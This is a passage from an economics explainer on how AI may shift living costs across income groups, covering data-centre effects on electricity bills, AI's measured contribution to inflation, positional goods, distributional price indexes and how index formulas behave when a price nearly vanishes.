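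The formula assumes that the asset's income does not change. If AI drives up rents as well, a landlord gains every month without selling anything. A statistician therefore has to split each increase in land prices in two. If a house's price rises by 15% and its rent by 10%, the rent increase belongs in the landlord's income, and the formula applies only to the 4.5% rise in the ratio of price to rent.

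### Have data centres raised electricity bills?

US electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation between 2019 and 2024. In 2025, residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a research survey partly funded by Google's charitable arm. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for all customers, a rise of 2.5% after inflation, and suggests that 2025 may have been a turning point.

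Changes in US electricity prices have varied widely by state. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that after inflation, prices rose in 27 states between 2019 and 2025 and fell in 23. Many people blame data centres, whose share of US electricity use grew from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, but some increases have other causes. California had one of the largest increases, and wildfires account for about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour of its prices. In Maine, repairs after the storms of 2024 are costing a typical customer of the main utility about $20 a month. S&P Global (2026) reported that a study for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, also concluded that the increases were regional. The utilities have an interest in that conclusion, but the state figures support it.

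In theory, a new data centre can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends 10 cents on its network and 6 cents on power for each kilowatt-hour it sells. A data centre then raises sales by a quarter, so the same network costs fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The utility has to buy from more expensive power stations, which raises the cost of power to 7 cents, and the total falls from 16 cents to 15. But if serving the data centre requires new lines that raise total network costs by half, the network costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and the total rises to 19. The outcome depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on whether the data centre pays for the new lines.

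Watten, Bistline and Blanford, of the research institute EPRI, estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that doubling data-centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5%. Data centres tend to be built where power is cheap, so a simple comparison could hide any price increase they cause. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow those highways, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres, for reasons unrelated to today's electricity prices. The method works only if the old road plan affects electricity prices in no other way once population and economic activity are accounted for. That is a strong assumption, because the 50 states differ in climate, fuels and regulators.

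In New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University tracks electricity bills in much smaller areas, nearly 23,000 of them across 24 states. Bills were $2.09 a month higher in areas with a data centre. The difference was only $0.90, which could easily be chance, when those areas were compared with others that had similar bills beforehand. Utilities set their rates for a whole service territory, so a second comparison, between utilities, is more informative. It showed no clear effect.

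A third study, from the University of Southern California, did find a small increase. NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates* summarizes it under the subtitle "Don't Blame the Data Centers". NCEA is a think tank that blames rising prices on wind and solar power, and one of the study's two authors co-wrote the summary.

| Study | What it compares | Effect on households |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | States, 2015–2024 | Prices 3.5% lower when capacity doubles |
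| New Jersey State Policy Lab | Small areas and utilities, 2014–2024 | From $2.00 less to $2.09 more on a $164 monthly bill |
| Southern California study, in NCEA | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Prices 0.62% higher when capacity doubles |

In the Southern California study, the increase occurred mainly at rural cooperatives and municipal utilities, which are less able to protect themselves against higher wholesale prices. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers, showed no significant effect.

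All three studies compare places with more data centres to places with fewer. If a data centre in Virginia raises costs for every household from New Jersey to Illinois, comparisons within that region will miss the increase. This may be happening in PJM, the electricity market that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available in a future year. The price for most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day to $269.92 in the auction for 2025/26. A household that draws 2 kilowatts when demand peaks would pay about $15 a month more if its utility passed on the whole increase, far more than any estimate in the table.

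The consultancy E3 attributes part of this jump to growing demand, mainly from data centres (*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, 2026). PJM also points to tighter supply and changes in its auction rules. E3 notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory likewise found PJM to be an exception to the general pattern, in which prices rose least where demand grew.

Up to 2024, data centres had little effect on the average household's electricity bill and may not have raised it at all. Since 2025, they have probably raised bills in PJM. These findings come from a time when most data centres were much smaller than those now planned for AI.

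In *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas modelled hourly wholesale electricity prices in 22 regions, with and without the planned data centres. They expect data centres to add 0.02 to 0.05 percentage points to US inflation in 2026, and 0.04 to 0.13 points in 2030. The 2030 figure would be 1.02 points if all the planned centres ran at full power, but nobody knows how many companies will build. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* reports another projection, in which wholesale electricity costs rise by up to 57% by 2030, with the largest increases in Virginia and Texas.

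These inflation figures look small because electricity makes up only 1.27% of consumer spending. An effect of 0.13 points implies household electricity prices would be about 10% higher, or $16 a month on a $164 bill. That is 0.8% of the budget of a household that spends $2,000 a month and 0.2% for one that spends $8,000. The real gap is narrower because richer households use more electricity, but the estimates above are averages and do not show it. To find the effect by income, a statistician would need to combine each utility's prices with the bills of its poorer and richer customers.

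### Has AI raised inflation overall?

AI raises the prices of other things besides electricity, because data centres also compete for memory chips, equipment and builders. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) tries to measure AI's overall effect on prices, and estimates that it has added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation.

Abo-Zaid first built a quarterly index of AI activity by averaging four series: investment in computing equipment, software and research; the stock of related capital; data-centre construction; and AI patents. He then used regression to estimate how much higher inflation tends to be in quarters when the index rises quickly. Multiplying the regression slope by each quarter's rise in the index gives AI's "contribution" for that quarter. The average contribution is 0.20 points, or 0.16 after allowing for other influences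 such as energy prices and supply bottlenecks. Versions that use consumer prices give averages from 0.18 to 0.29 points.

These results are much weaker than they look. The index counts all investment in software, computing equipment and research as AI, although most of it had little to do with AI for much of the period. The stock of capital also includes ordinary commercial buildings. In a boom, businesses invest more and prices rise faster, so investment and prices would move together even if AI had no effect. Abo-Zaid acknowledges this and calls the contributions associations, "not causal effects".

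The estimate also depends heavily on what goes into the index. The 0.2 figure uses only 46 quarters because the data on data centres begin in 2014. The contribution since 2007 is between 0.03 and 0.06 points if the index excludes data centres, about zero if it includes only patents, and more than one point if it includes only the capital stock.

The published margins of error leave out uncertainty about the slope, because Abo-Zaid calculates them only from how much the contribution varies between quarters. The AI index rises in most quarters, so multiplying it by any positive slope, however uncertain, gives an average that appears reliably above zero. The margins therefore confirm only the undisputed fact that AI activity has grown.

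Abo-Zaid also compared industries and found that, after late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries whose workers do a lot of analysis and creative thinking than in those whose workers do little. In the study described earlier, Highfill and Samuels found that prices grew more slowly in the industries that used AI most. The two studies define AI industries differently and cover different years. Goods prices surged in 2022 and then cooled while services prices kept climbing, so each result could reflect the timing of ordinary inflation. For now, it is more reliable to add up the price effects that economists can trace, such as those on electricity and memory chips.

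### Ten households and one sea view

Some goods stay scarce however much an economy produces. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth can give everyone more food and clothing but not more of what he called positional goods, such as a secluded house or a senior job. As people get richer, they compete harder for these goods, which Hirsch compared to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Prices rise, quiet places get crowded, and employers ask for higher qualifications for the same jobs.

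In a hypothetical village, ten households earn $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000 a year. Only one house has a sea view, and each household would spend up to a fifth of its income to rent it. The second-richest household drops out of the bidding at $18,000, so the richest gets the house for just over that. If everyone's income doubles, the second-richest household stays in until $36,000, and the richest pays twice as much for the same view, which doubles the landlord's income. All ten households can buy twice as much of everything else, but nobody is better housed.

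Uneven income gains change who gets the house with the view. If only the second-richest household's income doubles, from $90,000 to $180,000, it will bid up to $36,000. The current tenant can pay at most $20,000, so the second-richest household gets the house for just over that. A price index would record an 11% rise in rent, but the former tenant, whose income had not changed, would have needed to pay $36,000 to stay, twice its old rent.

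The economist Robert Frank showed that a similar contest can arise over goods that builders and factories can easily produce. A family may want a large house mainly because a small one looks shabby beside its neighbours', or because the best schools are in areas with large houses. When one family moves to a larger house, others feel they must do the same. To afford it, they work longer hours and save less, which neighbours don't see. Building more large houses does not end the contest, because families are competing to have a larger house than others.

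An ordinary price index handles the sea view reasonably well, because the doubled rent is a real price increase. It does worse with Frank's positional goods, which people value partly for how they compare with what others have. If every house becomes a tenth larger at the same price, a quality-adjusted index records a fall in the price of housing. The extra room is useful, but it no longer has the value that comes from having more space than the neighbours, because their houses have grown too.

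The same applies to some cognitive services. A well-written cover letter used to help a job applicant stand out. Now that AI can write one for anybody, the price of a good letter has collapsed, but applicants as a group are no more likely to be hired. To measure what status costs, a statistician could track the price of holding a fixed rank, such as living near a school in the top tenth, alongside the price of a fixed product.

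### How to tell whether a good confers status

Researchers can ask people how much they care about their position relative to others. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two incomes. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. Far fewer cared about their relative position when the question was about holidays. Such answers are hypothetical, though, and people may not like to admit to envy.

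The economist Ori Heffetz examined status goods without asking people about envy. In a study published in 2011, he asked Americans how quickly they would notice that another household spent more than average on each of 31 kinds of goods and services. The answers form a visibility index, with cars and clothes near the top and insurance near the bottom. If people spend to impress others, visible goods should take a growing share of spending as incomes rise. Heffetz found that visibility could account for up to a third of the differences between goods in how strongly spending responds to income. Cigarettes are also among the most visible goods, however, so visibility doesn't prove that a good confers status.

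Experiments come closer to isolating the motive. Imas describes one with Kristof Madarasz in which people bid for a product after learning that a random group of others would not be allowed to have it. This roughly doubled what they were willing to pay for the same product. The bidders were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone. They seemed to value having something that others wanted and could not get.

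### Will people pay more for the human touch?

In a second experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel offered people art prints. When a print was the only copy instead of one of many, its value rose by 44% if a person had made it but by only 21% if AI had. Imas thinks people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

Imas therefore predicts that as AI makes standard products cheap, people will spend what they save on goods and services whose value depends on the person providing them. This "relational sector" includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts, and its broad categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Starbucks, for example, tried to automate more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. People's desire for things that others lack is hard to satisfy, so spending on them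 can keep growing. Richer households also spend disproportionately on services such as restaurant meals and education. Imas claims that labour's share of total income will remain substantial, but not that it will rise.

A reply beneath the essay, evidently from Trammell, challenges the use of rich households' spending today to predict how everyone will spend in the future. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on performers, because inventors kept creating other things to buy. A medieval lord's budget would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 a year spends money today. AI will speed up the invention of new products, so it could draw spending away from human services even as incomes grow.

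Imas answers that machine-made goods displaced craftsmen when most people were too poor to pay for more than the basics, and that people may return to buying handmade goods once the basics are cheap. After two centuries of growth, this has not yet happened for crafts, though it still could. The evidence for care and teaching is also indirect, because the experiments measured how much people value being the only owner of a print, and wanting something others lack is not usually why a patient wants a nurse.

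Household surveys could help settle the question. A statistician would compare households with the same real income in different years to see whether the share they spend on human services is growing. If that share falls while richer households still spend more on these services than poorer ones, Trammell is right. It would also help to compare what people pay for lessons from a human tutor and from an AI tutor of equal quality.

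### Could AI make scarce goods less scarce?

Cheaper construction would help buyers most where there is room to build. A $500,000 house might sit on land worth $200,000, which is close to land's average share of home values nationally. If robots and better design halve the cost of the building from $300,000 to $150,000, a new house on an equally expensive plot costs $350,000, or 30% less. But if the town allows no new homes, the same number of buyers compete for the same houses, and the price stays at $500,000. The saving then goes to anyone who already owns a vacant plot with permission to build, which is now worth $350,000. Separate figures for land and building costs would show which was happening.

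Planning rules may therefore matter more than robots. AI might shorten the wait for a permit by helping builders prepare applications and officials check them, but it can just as easily help neighbours write objections.

Physical infrastructure partly limits how far electricity prices can fall. Kay and colleagues note that wholesale power accounts for only about half of what customers pay. Even if AI helped invent a power station that cost nothing to run, bills would fall by about half at most unless the wires became cheaper too. Over the next few years, construction will be the bottleneck. Watten and colleagues found that growing demand lowered prices partly by bringing in new power stations that were cheaper than the old ones, but they warn that shortages of turbines and transformers, tariffs on solar panels and slow permits could reverse this. In the Dallas model, data centres' effect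 on inflation in 2030 nearly doubles if only a quarter of the planned solar growth goes ahead and no onshore wind farms are added.

Some status goods could become more plentiful. A taller building gives more households a sea view, if planners allow it. No technology can put every child in the best tenth of schools, but good AI tutors might make parents care less about which school their child attends. If homes near the best schools then lost their price premium, that would suggest parents had been paying for teaching, whereas a lasting premium would mean they had probably been paying for rank.

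## Building a price index for each income group

After measuring the price changes, a statistician weights them by each income group's spending. The official index uses the combined spending of all households. If AI services get cheaper while housing and energy get more expensive, the index for the poorest fifth can rise while the official one falls.

### From official weights to group weights

Jaravel (2024), in *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, builds group indexes for the United States from public data. The procedure starts from the official CPI weights instead of new ones, which keeps the group indexes consistent with the published inflation rate. It has four steps:

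1. Take each category's official weight, which is its share of all household spending.
2. Use the Consumer Expenditure Survey, which asks households what they buy, to work out what fraction of the category's sales goes to the group.
3. Multiply the weight by the fraction, then scale the results so that the group's shares add up to 100%.
4. Average the official price changes using the group's shares, and update the shares as prices change.

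Write w for a category's official weight, f for the fraction of its sales that goes to the group, and s for the group's spending share. Then:

s = (f × w) ÷ Σ (f × w)

group index = Σ s × (p₁ ÷ p₀)

The second line is the Laspeyres formula from the designer's example, with the group's shares in place of hers.

Suppose an economy has only two households, both of them tenants. Household L spends $30,000 a year and household H spends $120,000.

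| | Official weight | L's part of sales | L's spending share | H's spending share | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive services | 13.0% | 7.7% | 5% | 15% | −80% |
| Housing | 33.0% | 27.3% | 45% | 30% | +20% |
| Energy | 5.2% | 38.5% | 10% | 4% | +30% |
| Everything else | 48.8% | 16.4% | 40% | 51% | 0% |

For housing, 33% × 27.3% = 9%, so L's rent makes up 9% of all spending in the economy. L does 20% of all spending, and 9% is 45% of that. The price changes then give the two indexes:

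L: 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.08

H: 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.04 × 1.3 + 0.51 × 1 = 0.952

L's cost of living rises by 8% and H's falls by 4.8%. L needs another $2,400 a year to buy the same things as before, and H needs $5,760 less.

Once a year, the BLS takes new weights from the survey, based on what people bought two years earlier. Between these revisions, it adjusts each good's share by multiplying it by the good's price change and dividing by the change in the whole index. After this adjustment, housing makes up 50% of L's spending, and cognitive services make up only 3.2% of H's. If the same price changes happened again, L's index would rise by another 12.9%. H's would rise by 6.7%, more than canceling its earlier fall. The adjustment assumes that households keep buying the same quantities, which is unlikely after an 80% price cut.

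With real data, most of the work is matching the survey to the prices. The survey has about 600 spending categories, the BLS publishes national price series for only 181 of the 211 categories that Jaravel uses, and the lists change over the years. Where a series is missing, Jaravel uses the price of the next broader category. Before splitting the data by group, Jaravel checked that the method reproduced the official index for all households almost exactly. Anyone building group indexes should run the same check, because a matching error could easily look like a difference between rich and poor.

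### One dollar, one vote

The index for the two households combined falls by 2.2%, because H does four fifths of the spending:

0.2 × 8% − 0.8 × 4.8% = −2.2%

The official CPI is an average of this kind. Prais showed in 1958 that a standard CPI weights each household's own index by its total spending, as Ley (2005) recounts in *Whose inflation?*. Economists call this a plutocratic index, and they call one that counts every household equally a democratic index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative approaches to CPI aggregation* describes the two methods as "one dollar, one vote" and "one household, one vote". Here, the democratic index rises by 1.6%.

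A plutocratic index best reflects the spending of a fairly well-off household. Econbrowser (2021) reports Angus Deaton's estimate that in 1990 the US household whose budget most resembled the CPI's weights was at about the 75th percentile of spending.

In the past, the choice of method has made little difference to measured inflation. Martin (2025), in *Democratic Aggregation*, found that a democratic CPI rose faster than the official one between 2002 and 2021 by only about 0.08 percentage points a year. AI could widen this gap. Ley shows that its size depends on how unequal total spending is and on whether prices rise faster for necessities than for luxuries. In the example, the gap is 3.8 points, with the price of cognitive services, the luxury, collapsing while housing and energy prices rise.

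Franklin Fisher (2005) argues in *Price Index Aggregation* that the choice between the two averages depends on value judgements about the distribution of income, and that neither is satisfactory except in very special circumstances. A plutocratic index is the natural choice for converting total consumer spending into real terms, while a democratic index is closer to what people mean by the typical household. But neither average shows that L's costs rose by 8% while H's fell by 4.8%.

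Britain already publishes official group indexes with democratic weights. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in November 2026 that costs for the second-poorest tenth of households had risen by 4.1% in the year to September, against 3.7% for the second-richest tenth. Three months earlier, the poorer group had the lower rate, 2.7% against 2.8%. Electricity, gas and other fuels account for about 0.4 points of this half-percentage-point change in the gap. The regulator had raised its cap on household energy prices in July, mostly because wholesale gas had become more expensive. Poorer households were affected more because they spend a larger share of their budgets on energy.

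The British figures also show that weights can be out of date. ONS used 2025 weights for its figures up to September 2026 because of delays in processing the spending survey, and it will revise the figures once the new weights are ready. Old weights matter little for gas bills but more for AI services, because that market changes a lot in a year.

### Two decades of US group indexes

Jaravel found that prices rose by about 84% for the poorest Americans between 2002 and 2023, and by about 69% for the richest. The difference is only 0.41 percentage points a year, but it changes the picture of inequality. With the official CPI, real income grew by 7.8% in the bottom fifth of households between 2002 and 2019, and by 24.6% in the top fifth. With each group's own index, the figures are 2.4% and 25.5%. The income gap between the two groups therefore grew by 22.6% instead of 15.6%:

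1.246 ÷ 1.078 = 1.156

1.255 ÷ 1.024 = 1.226

If the poverty line had risen with the prices that poor households face, another 2.3 million Americans would have been below it by the end of 2023.

Five groups of products account for over 60% of the difference in inflation between the top and bottom fifths from 2002 to 2023:

| Product | Share of the inflation gap | Official CPI weight |
|---|---|---|
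| Rent, including owners' equivalent rent | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Vehicles | 15.8% | 5.5% |
| Airline fares | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Cigarettes | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Electricity | 6.0% | 2.9% |

A product widens the gap if its price rises faster than average and poorer households spend more of their budget on it, as with rent and electricity, which together explain 30% of the gap. A product also widens the gap if its price rises more slowly than average and richer households spend more of their budget on it, as with airline fares. Fares make up less than 1% of the CPI but explain 9% of the gap, so AI services could affect the gap considerably while their weight is still small. Some price changes in the table have causes other than technology or scarcity, such as the tax increases that raised cigarette prices.

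The Bureau of Labor Statistics has its own research series by income group, with similar results. *Comparison of R-CPI-I inflation rates by index population, 2006–23* gives average inflation of 2.66% a year for the lowest-income fifth and 2.38% for the highest, and inflation falls with each step up in income.

Gindelsky and Martin (2025), economists at US statistical agencies, reached a different conclusion by counting more kinds of spending. *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity* builds group indexes from the PCE data, which include health care paid for by governments and employers and bank services that customers pay for indirectly, for example through low interest on deposits. Between 2000 and 2023, inflation averaged 2.28% a year for the bottom fifth and 2.21% for the top fifth, and no two fifths differed by more than 0.13 percentage points. From 2012, the richest tenth had higher inflation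 than the poorest tenth.

The main reason is financial services and insurance, which take up 11% of the top fifth's spending in these data and 4.5% of the bottom fifth's. Prices for these services rose by 3.4% a year. The CPI leaves out most of this spending.

Jaravel's 22.6% therefore reflects only what households pay for directly, and it would probably be smaller with the wider definition. The narrower definition is better for judging whether a family can cover its bills. The wider one is still worth computing in a study of AI, because AI may make financial services such as investment advice much cheaper, and a CPI-based index would leave out part of what rich households gain from that.

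### Cheap coffee and expensive coffee

These indexes all assume that every group faces the same price change within a category. If poor families buy the cheapest coffee and rich families buy the best, the index still applies the same change in coffee prices to both. Jaravel calls this a fundamental limitation, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage* lists it as one reason to treat the bureau's own series with caution. The bureau's surveys record how much a household spends on a category but not which products it chose.

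Shop scanners record the exact product, so their data can reveal differences in inflation that the official categories hide. *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes Kunal Sangani's study of US supermarket prices and of purchases by about 60,000 households a year. Between 2021 and 2023, prices of food to eat at home rose by 2.4 percentage points more for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. The official categories show a difference of only 0.3 points.

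Sangani's explanation is that firms tend to pass on higher costs dollar for dollar, not as a percentage of the price. If the beans in a $4 bag of coffee and a $10 bag each go up by $1, the first bag becomes 25% more expensive and the second 10%. The poorest fifth buys coffee that is on average 24% cheaper than what the richest fifth buys, so the same dollar increase per bag means higher coffee inflation for the poorest fifth.

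The pattern was even stronger in Britain. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (Chen, Levell and O'Connell, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, uses records from 19,030 households that scanned all their groceries and household goods from mid-2021 to autumn 2023. It ranks products within each of 238 categories, such as colas, by price per unit, adjusted for pack size, and keeps the ranking fixed. Prices rose by about a third for products near the bottom of the ranking and by about a fifth for those near the top. As a result, the price of the basket bought by the tenth of households that spent least rose by about 7.5 percentage points more than that of the tenth that spent most. Nearly all of this difference came from which products households chose within categories, and allowing for people switching to other products reduced it only to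 7.1 points.

Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four earlier periods and did not find it. This fits Sangani's explanation, because costs were not rising sharply then. It also means that adding a few points to every group index would be wrong as a standard correction.

If AI reduces costs, the same mechanism could help poorer households. Suppose the computing cost of serving each subscriber falls by $5 a month and suppliers pass on the full saving. A $10 plan then becomes 50% cheaper and a $100 plan only 5% cheaper. But Jaravel also points to research on US packaged goods and health care that found lower inflation over long periods for the products rich people buy. Companies may well put their best improvements into their most expensive AI plans too. Without prices for each plan and a record of who subscribes to it, we don't know even the direction of the error.

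Averages for income groups also hide differences between households with the same income. O'Flaherty's *Look Within* measured grocery inflation for about 33,500 US households between 2019 and 2023. Prices rose by 24.9% for households with incomes below $25,000 and by 22.9% for those above $100,000. Across all households, the increase was 18.9% at the 10th percentile and 28.5% at the 90th, a gap about five times as wide as the one between the two income groups. Income explained less than 1% of the variation, and income, age, family size, race and neighbourhood together explained only about 12%.

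Groceries may be unusual because a shop sells dozens of near-identical products whose prices move separately. Still, AI use probably also varies a lot within each income group. A student and a pensioner can have the same low income but different reasons to pay for a chatbot. A statistician with household-level data should publish the spread within each group alongside its average.

### Who counts as poor?

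The results also depend on how households are ranked. When Chen and colleagues ranked them by income instead of spending, the gap between the top and bottom tenths fell from 7.5 to 4.4 points. Income in a single year is a rough guide to living standards, since a retired couple with savings may have little income and still live comfortably.

Students cause a similar problem, which matters for cognitive services such as teaching. In Jaravel's data for 2013, the poorest 5% of households spent 3.7% of their budget on college fees, compared with 3.3% for the richest 5%. Many of these poorest households are presumably students living on loans or their parents' money. A fall in the price of teaching would then appear to help the poor, even though much of the benefit would go to young people from well-off families. ONS uses the second and ninth tenths of households to represent low and high incomes,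 because unusual households can distort the figures for the first and last tenths.

Income also needs to be adjusted for household size. The usual US method divides income by the square root of the number of people in the household, so a family of four with $60,000 ranks equally with a single person with $30,000.

### Who buys digitally produced goods?

Economists have not yet measured how AI affects the prices different groups pay, but they have tried to measure this for earlier digital technology. Arvai and Mann (2026), in *Consumption Inequality in the Digital Age*, find that high-income households buy more goods and services made with digital technology, and that these products have become cheaper relative to others. Richer households therefore gain more from the price changes.

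Arvai and Mann set out the method in an earlier version of the paper (2023). For each of 61 US industries, they calculated the share of capital that consists of computers, software and similar equipment. They then used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, to include suppliers' technology. The digital content of a loaf of bread, for example, includes computers at the flour mill as well as at the bakery. Finally, they matched the results to the Consumer Expenditure Survey to calculate the average digital content of each income group's spending.

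Digital content was high for finance, insurance and education, and low for food and clothing. The richest households' spending had about 13% more digital content than the poorest households', and most of that difference was between the bottom 30% and everyone else.

Goods with a share of digital content 10 percentage points higher tended to have annual inflation about 0.4 points lower. Arvai and Mann applied this relationship to the 3-point difference in digital content between the top and bottom of the income distribution. Over the 22 years from 1996 to 2017, this adds up to a 2.8% difference in the cost of living, almost half of the actual difference between the top and bottom.

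That estimate is less solid than the finding about who buys what. Arvai and Mann (2022), a still earlier version, put the difference in digital content at 2 percentage points, from about 15% to 17%, and with that figure the same calculation gives 1.9%. The link between digital content and inflation also weakens once they allow for cheap imports. Housing and fuel, which have little digital content, had some of the fastest price rises, but for other reasons. Part of the apparent saving from computers may therefore just reflect the rising price of scarce goods.

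Price changes matter more when combined with changes in pay. Digital technology raised incomes most at the top and bottom and least in the middle, because it replaced a lot of routine work, so a graph of income gains from poor to rich is U-shaped. In Arvai and Mann's model, price changes reduce the gain at the bottom and increase it at the top, which turns the U into a J. In the 2023 version, digital technology since 1960 was worth 87% of initial income to high-skilled households, about 50% to those at the bottom and about 10% to those in the middle. The simulation has only a few types of worker, so the J shape is more believable than the exact percentages.

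### What an AI version would need

The spending data in Arvai and Mann's 2023 version give a rough idea of how realistic households L and H are. In 2017, education and professional services together took up 0.8% of spending in the poorest tenth and 4.1% in the richest. Real estate, which here includes the rental value of owners' homes, took up 26.1% and 28.8%, and utilities 5.5% and 2.7%. Using these shares with the price changes from the example gives:

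| | Poorest tenth | Richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Education and professional services (−80%) | −0.6 | −3.3 |
| Real estate (+20%) | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| Utilities (+30%) | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Change in index | +6.2% | +3.3% |

Both indexes now rise, and the gap between them is about 3 points instead of nearly 13. The ratio of rich to poor spending shares on cognitive services is larger than in the example, but both shares are much smaller. The calculation is crude because AI cannot replace everything a school or law firm does, and some cognitive services are in other categories, such as finance and software. Still, it suggests that housing prices could easily outweigh AI prices in both groups' budgets.

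To do better, a statistician would need to know how much AI goes into each product. Arvai and Mann could measure computers as part of a firm's capital because firms usually own them. But most firms pay a supplier for AI by the token, so an accountancy firm that relies on it heavily may own hardly any AI equipment. The best substitute is data on each industry's spending on AI services, which Highfill and Samuels have already asked for. Statisticians could then use input-output tables to trace that spending through to what households buy, but the detailed US tables come out only every five years. Arvai and Mann had to use the 2012 table for every year from 2005 to 2017, and a table that old would be a bigger problem for AI because it would predate chatbots.

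The prices have to come from actual bills for a fixed piece of work, such as a simple will, because the amount of AI used in a product doesn't show how much cheaper it has become. A law firm might use AI for half its work and keep its fees the same. Cheap and expensive providers need separate figures because different income groups use them.

The household spending survey would need separate entries for AI subscriptions, human tutoring and professional advice, and a record of which plan people pay for. It would also need more respondents. In Arvai and Mann's data, each of the two parts of the US survey covered only 2,500 to 3,000 households a year, or 500 to 600 in each fifth of the income distribution. If 5% of the poorest fifth paid for an AI service, the weight of AI services in that group's index would depend on 25 to 30 households. Combining several years would give a larger sample,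 but the market would have changed in the meantime. Bank and card records could cover far more subscribers, if researchers can link the records to income and household size.

The data should also show when each household first bought a service. In *Has Consumption Inequality Increased With Income Inequality?*, Decker describes the economist Ezra Oberfield's point that a good's price can fall before poorer people start buying it. Suppose a rich family pays $60 an hour for tutoring, and AI lowers the price to $6. A poor family that could never afford a tutor now hires one. The rich family's index falls, but the poor family's stays the same because tutoring had no weight in it, so the indexes leave out the poor family's gain from having a tutor for the first time.

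Decker writes that Jaravel and Lashkari took this problem into account and still found that inflation had been higher for the poor. But they studied ordinary price changes over past decades. When prices fall by 94% in a year, many more households may start buying something they could not afford before, and an index based only on their old spending would leave out most of their gain.

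## Why ordinary index formulas fail when a price nearly vanishes

The group indexes in the previous section use the Laspeyres formula. When a price falls by 90% or more, choosing another formula can change the answer by tens of percentage points, even with perfect data on prices and spending.

### One price fall, four answers

A household spends $1,000 a month, $200 of it on cognitive services and $800 on everything else. The price of the services then falls to one sixteenth, almost exactly the yearly fall that Korinek and McKelvey measured for AI answers. Other prices stay the same.

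The saving depends on how easily the household can use the services in place of other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a good becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. With σ = 0.5, as we assume here, a 16-fold fall in the relative price raises relative use only 4-fold.

The simplest tastes to work with have the same σ at all prices and incomes. Economists call them CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. Write p for the price of the services and r for the price of everything else. The least that a household must spend to reach a given standard of living is then:

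cost = k × [a × p^(1−σ) + (1 − a) × r^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here k stands for the standard of living. If both goods come in units that cost $1 at the start, a is the initial spending share of the services, 0.2. Dividing the new cost by the old one removes k and gives the true cost-of-living index:

[0.2 × (1/16)^0.5 + 0.8]² = (0.05 + 0.8)² = 0.7225

The household can therefore live as well as before on $722.50. It would buy 680 units of services for $42.50 and 680 units of everything else, where it used to buy 200 and 800. These two baskets are all that the ordinary formulas need:

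| Formula | Calculation | Change in the cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (old basket) | $812.50 ÷ $1,000 | −19% |
| Paasche (new basket) | $722.50 ÷ $1,360 | −47% |
| Fisher | √(0.8125 × 0.531) | −34% |
| True cost | $722.50 ÷ $1,000 | −28% |

The Fisher index is the usual compromise, but it overstates the fall by more than 6 points. It is a close approximation for many kinds of tastes when prices change a little, but this change is too large. The Sato-Vartia index, one of the formulas in Jaravel's survey, gives exactly 28%. It uses a special average of the old and new spending shares, 20% and 5.9%, and needs no estimate of σ. However, economists derived it from CES tastes, so it is exact only if the household has such tastes.

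### The most that a free service can save

If the services become free, the true index is 0.8², or 0.64. The household saves 36% and no more, because it still needs 640 units of everything else to live as well as before, however much advice it gets. Most of that saving has already arrived when the price reaches one sixteenth. For any σ below 1, the limit is:

largest possible saving = 1 − (1 − share)^(1/(1−σ))

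With σ at 0.5 and a spending share of 2%, the limit is about 4%, twice what the Laspeyres formula gives.

There is no such limit when σ is 1 or more. The table shows how many times further the household's money goes, still with an initial share of 20%:

| σ | Price falls to 1/16 | Price falls to 1/256 | Price falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 3.03 | No limit |
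| 2 | 4 | 52 | No limit |

The bottom row is hard to believe for a whole household budget. With σ at 2, the household could live as well as before on $250 a month, using 3,200 units of cognitive services and only 50 units of everything else. More cognitive services, such as tax advice, would not make up for losing most of its food and housing. But an elasticity of 2 could be reasonable for the choice between an AI tutor and a human one. The right value depends on how broadly the statistician groups the goods.

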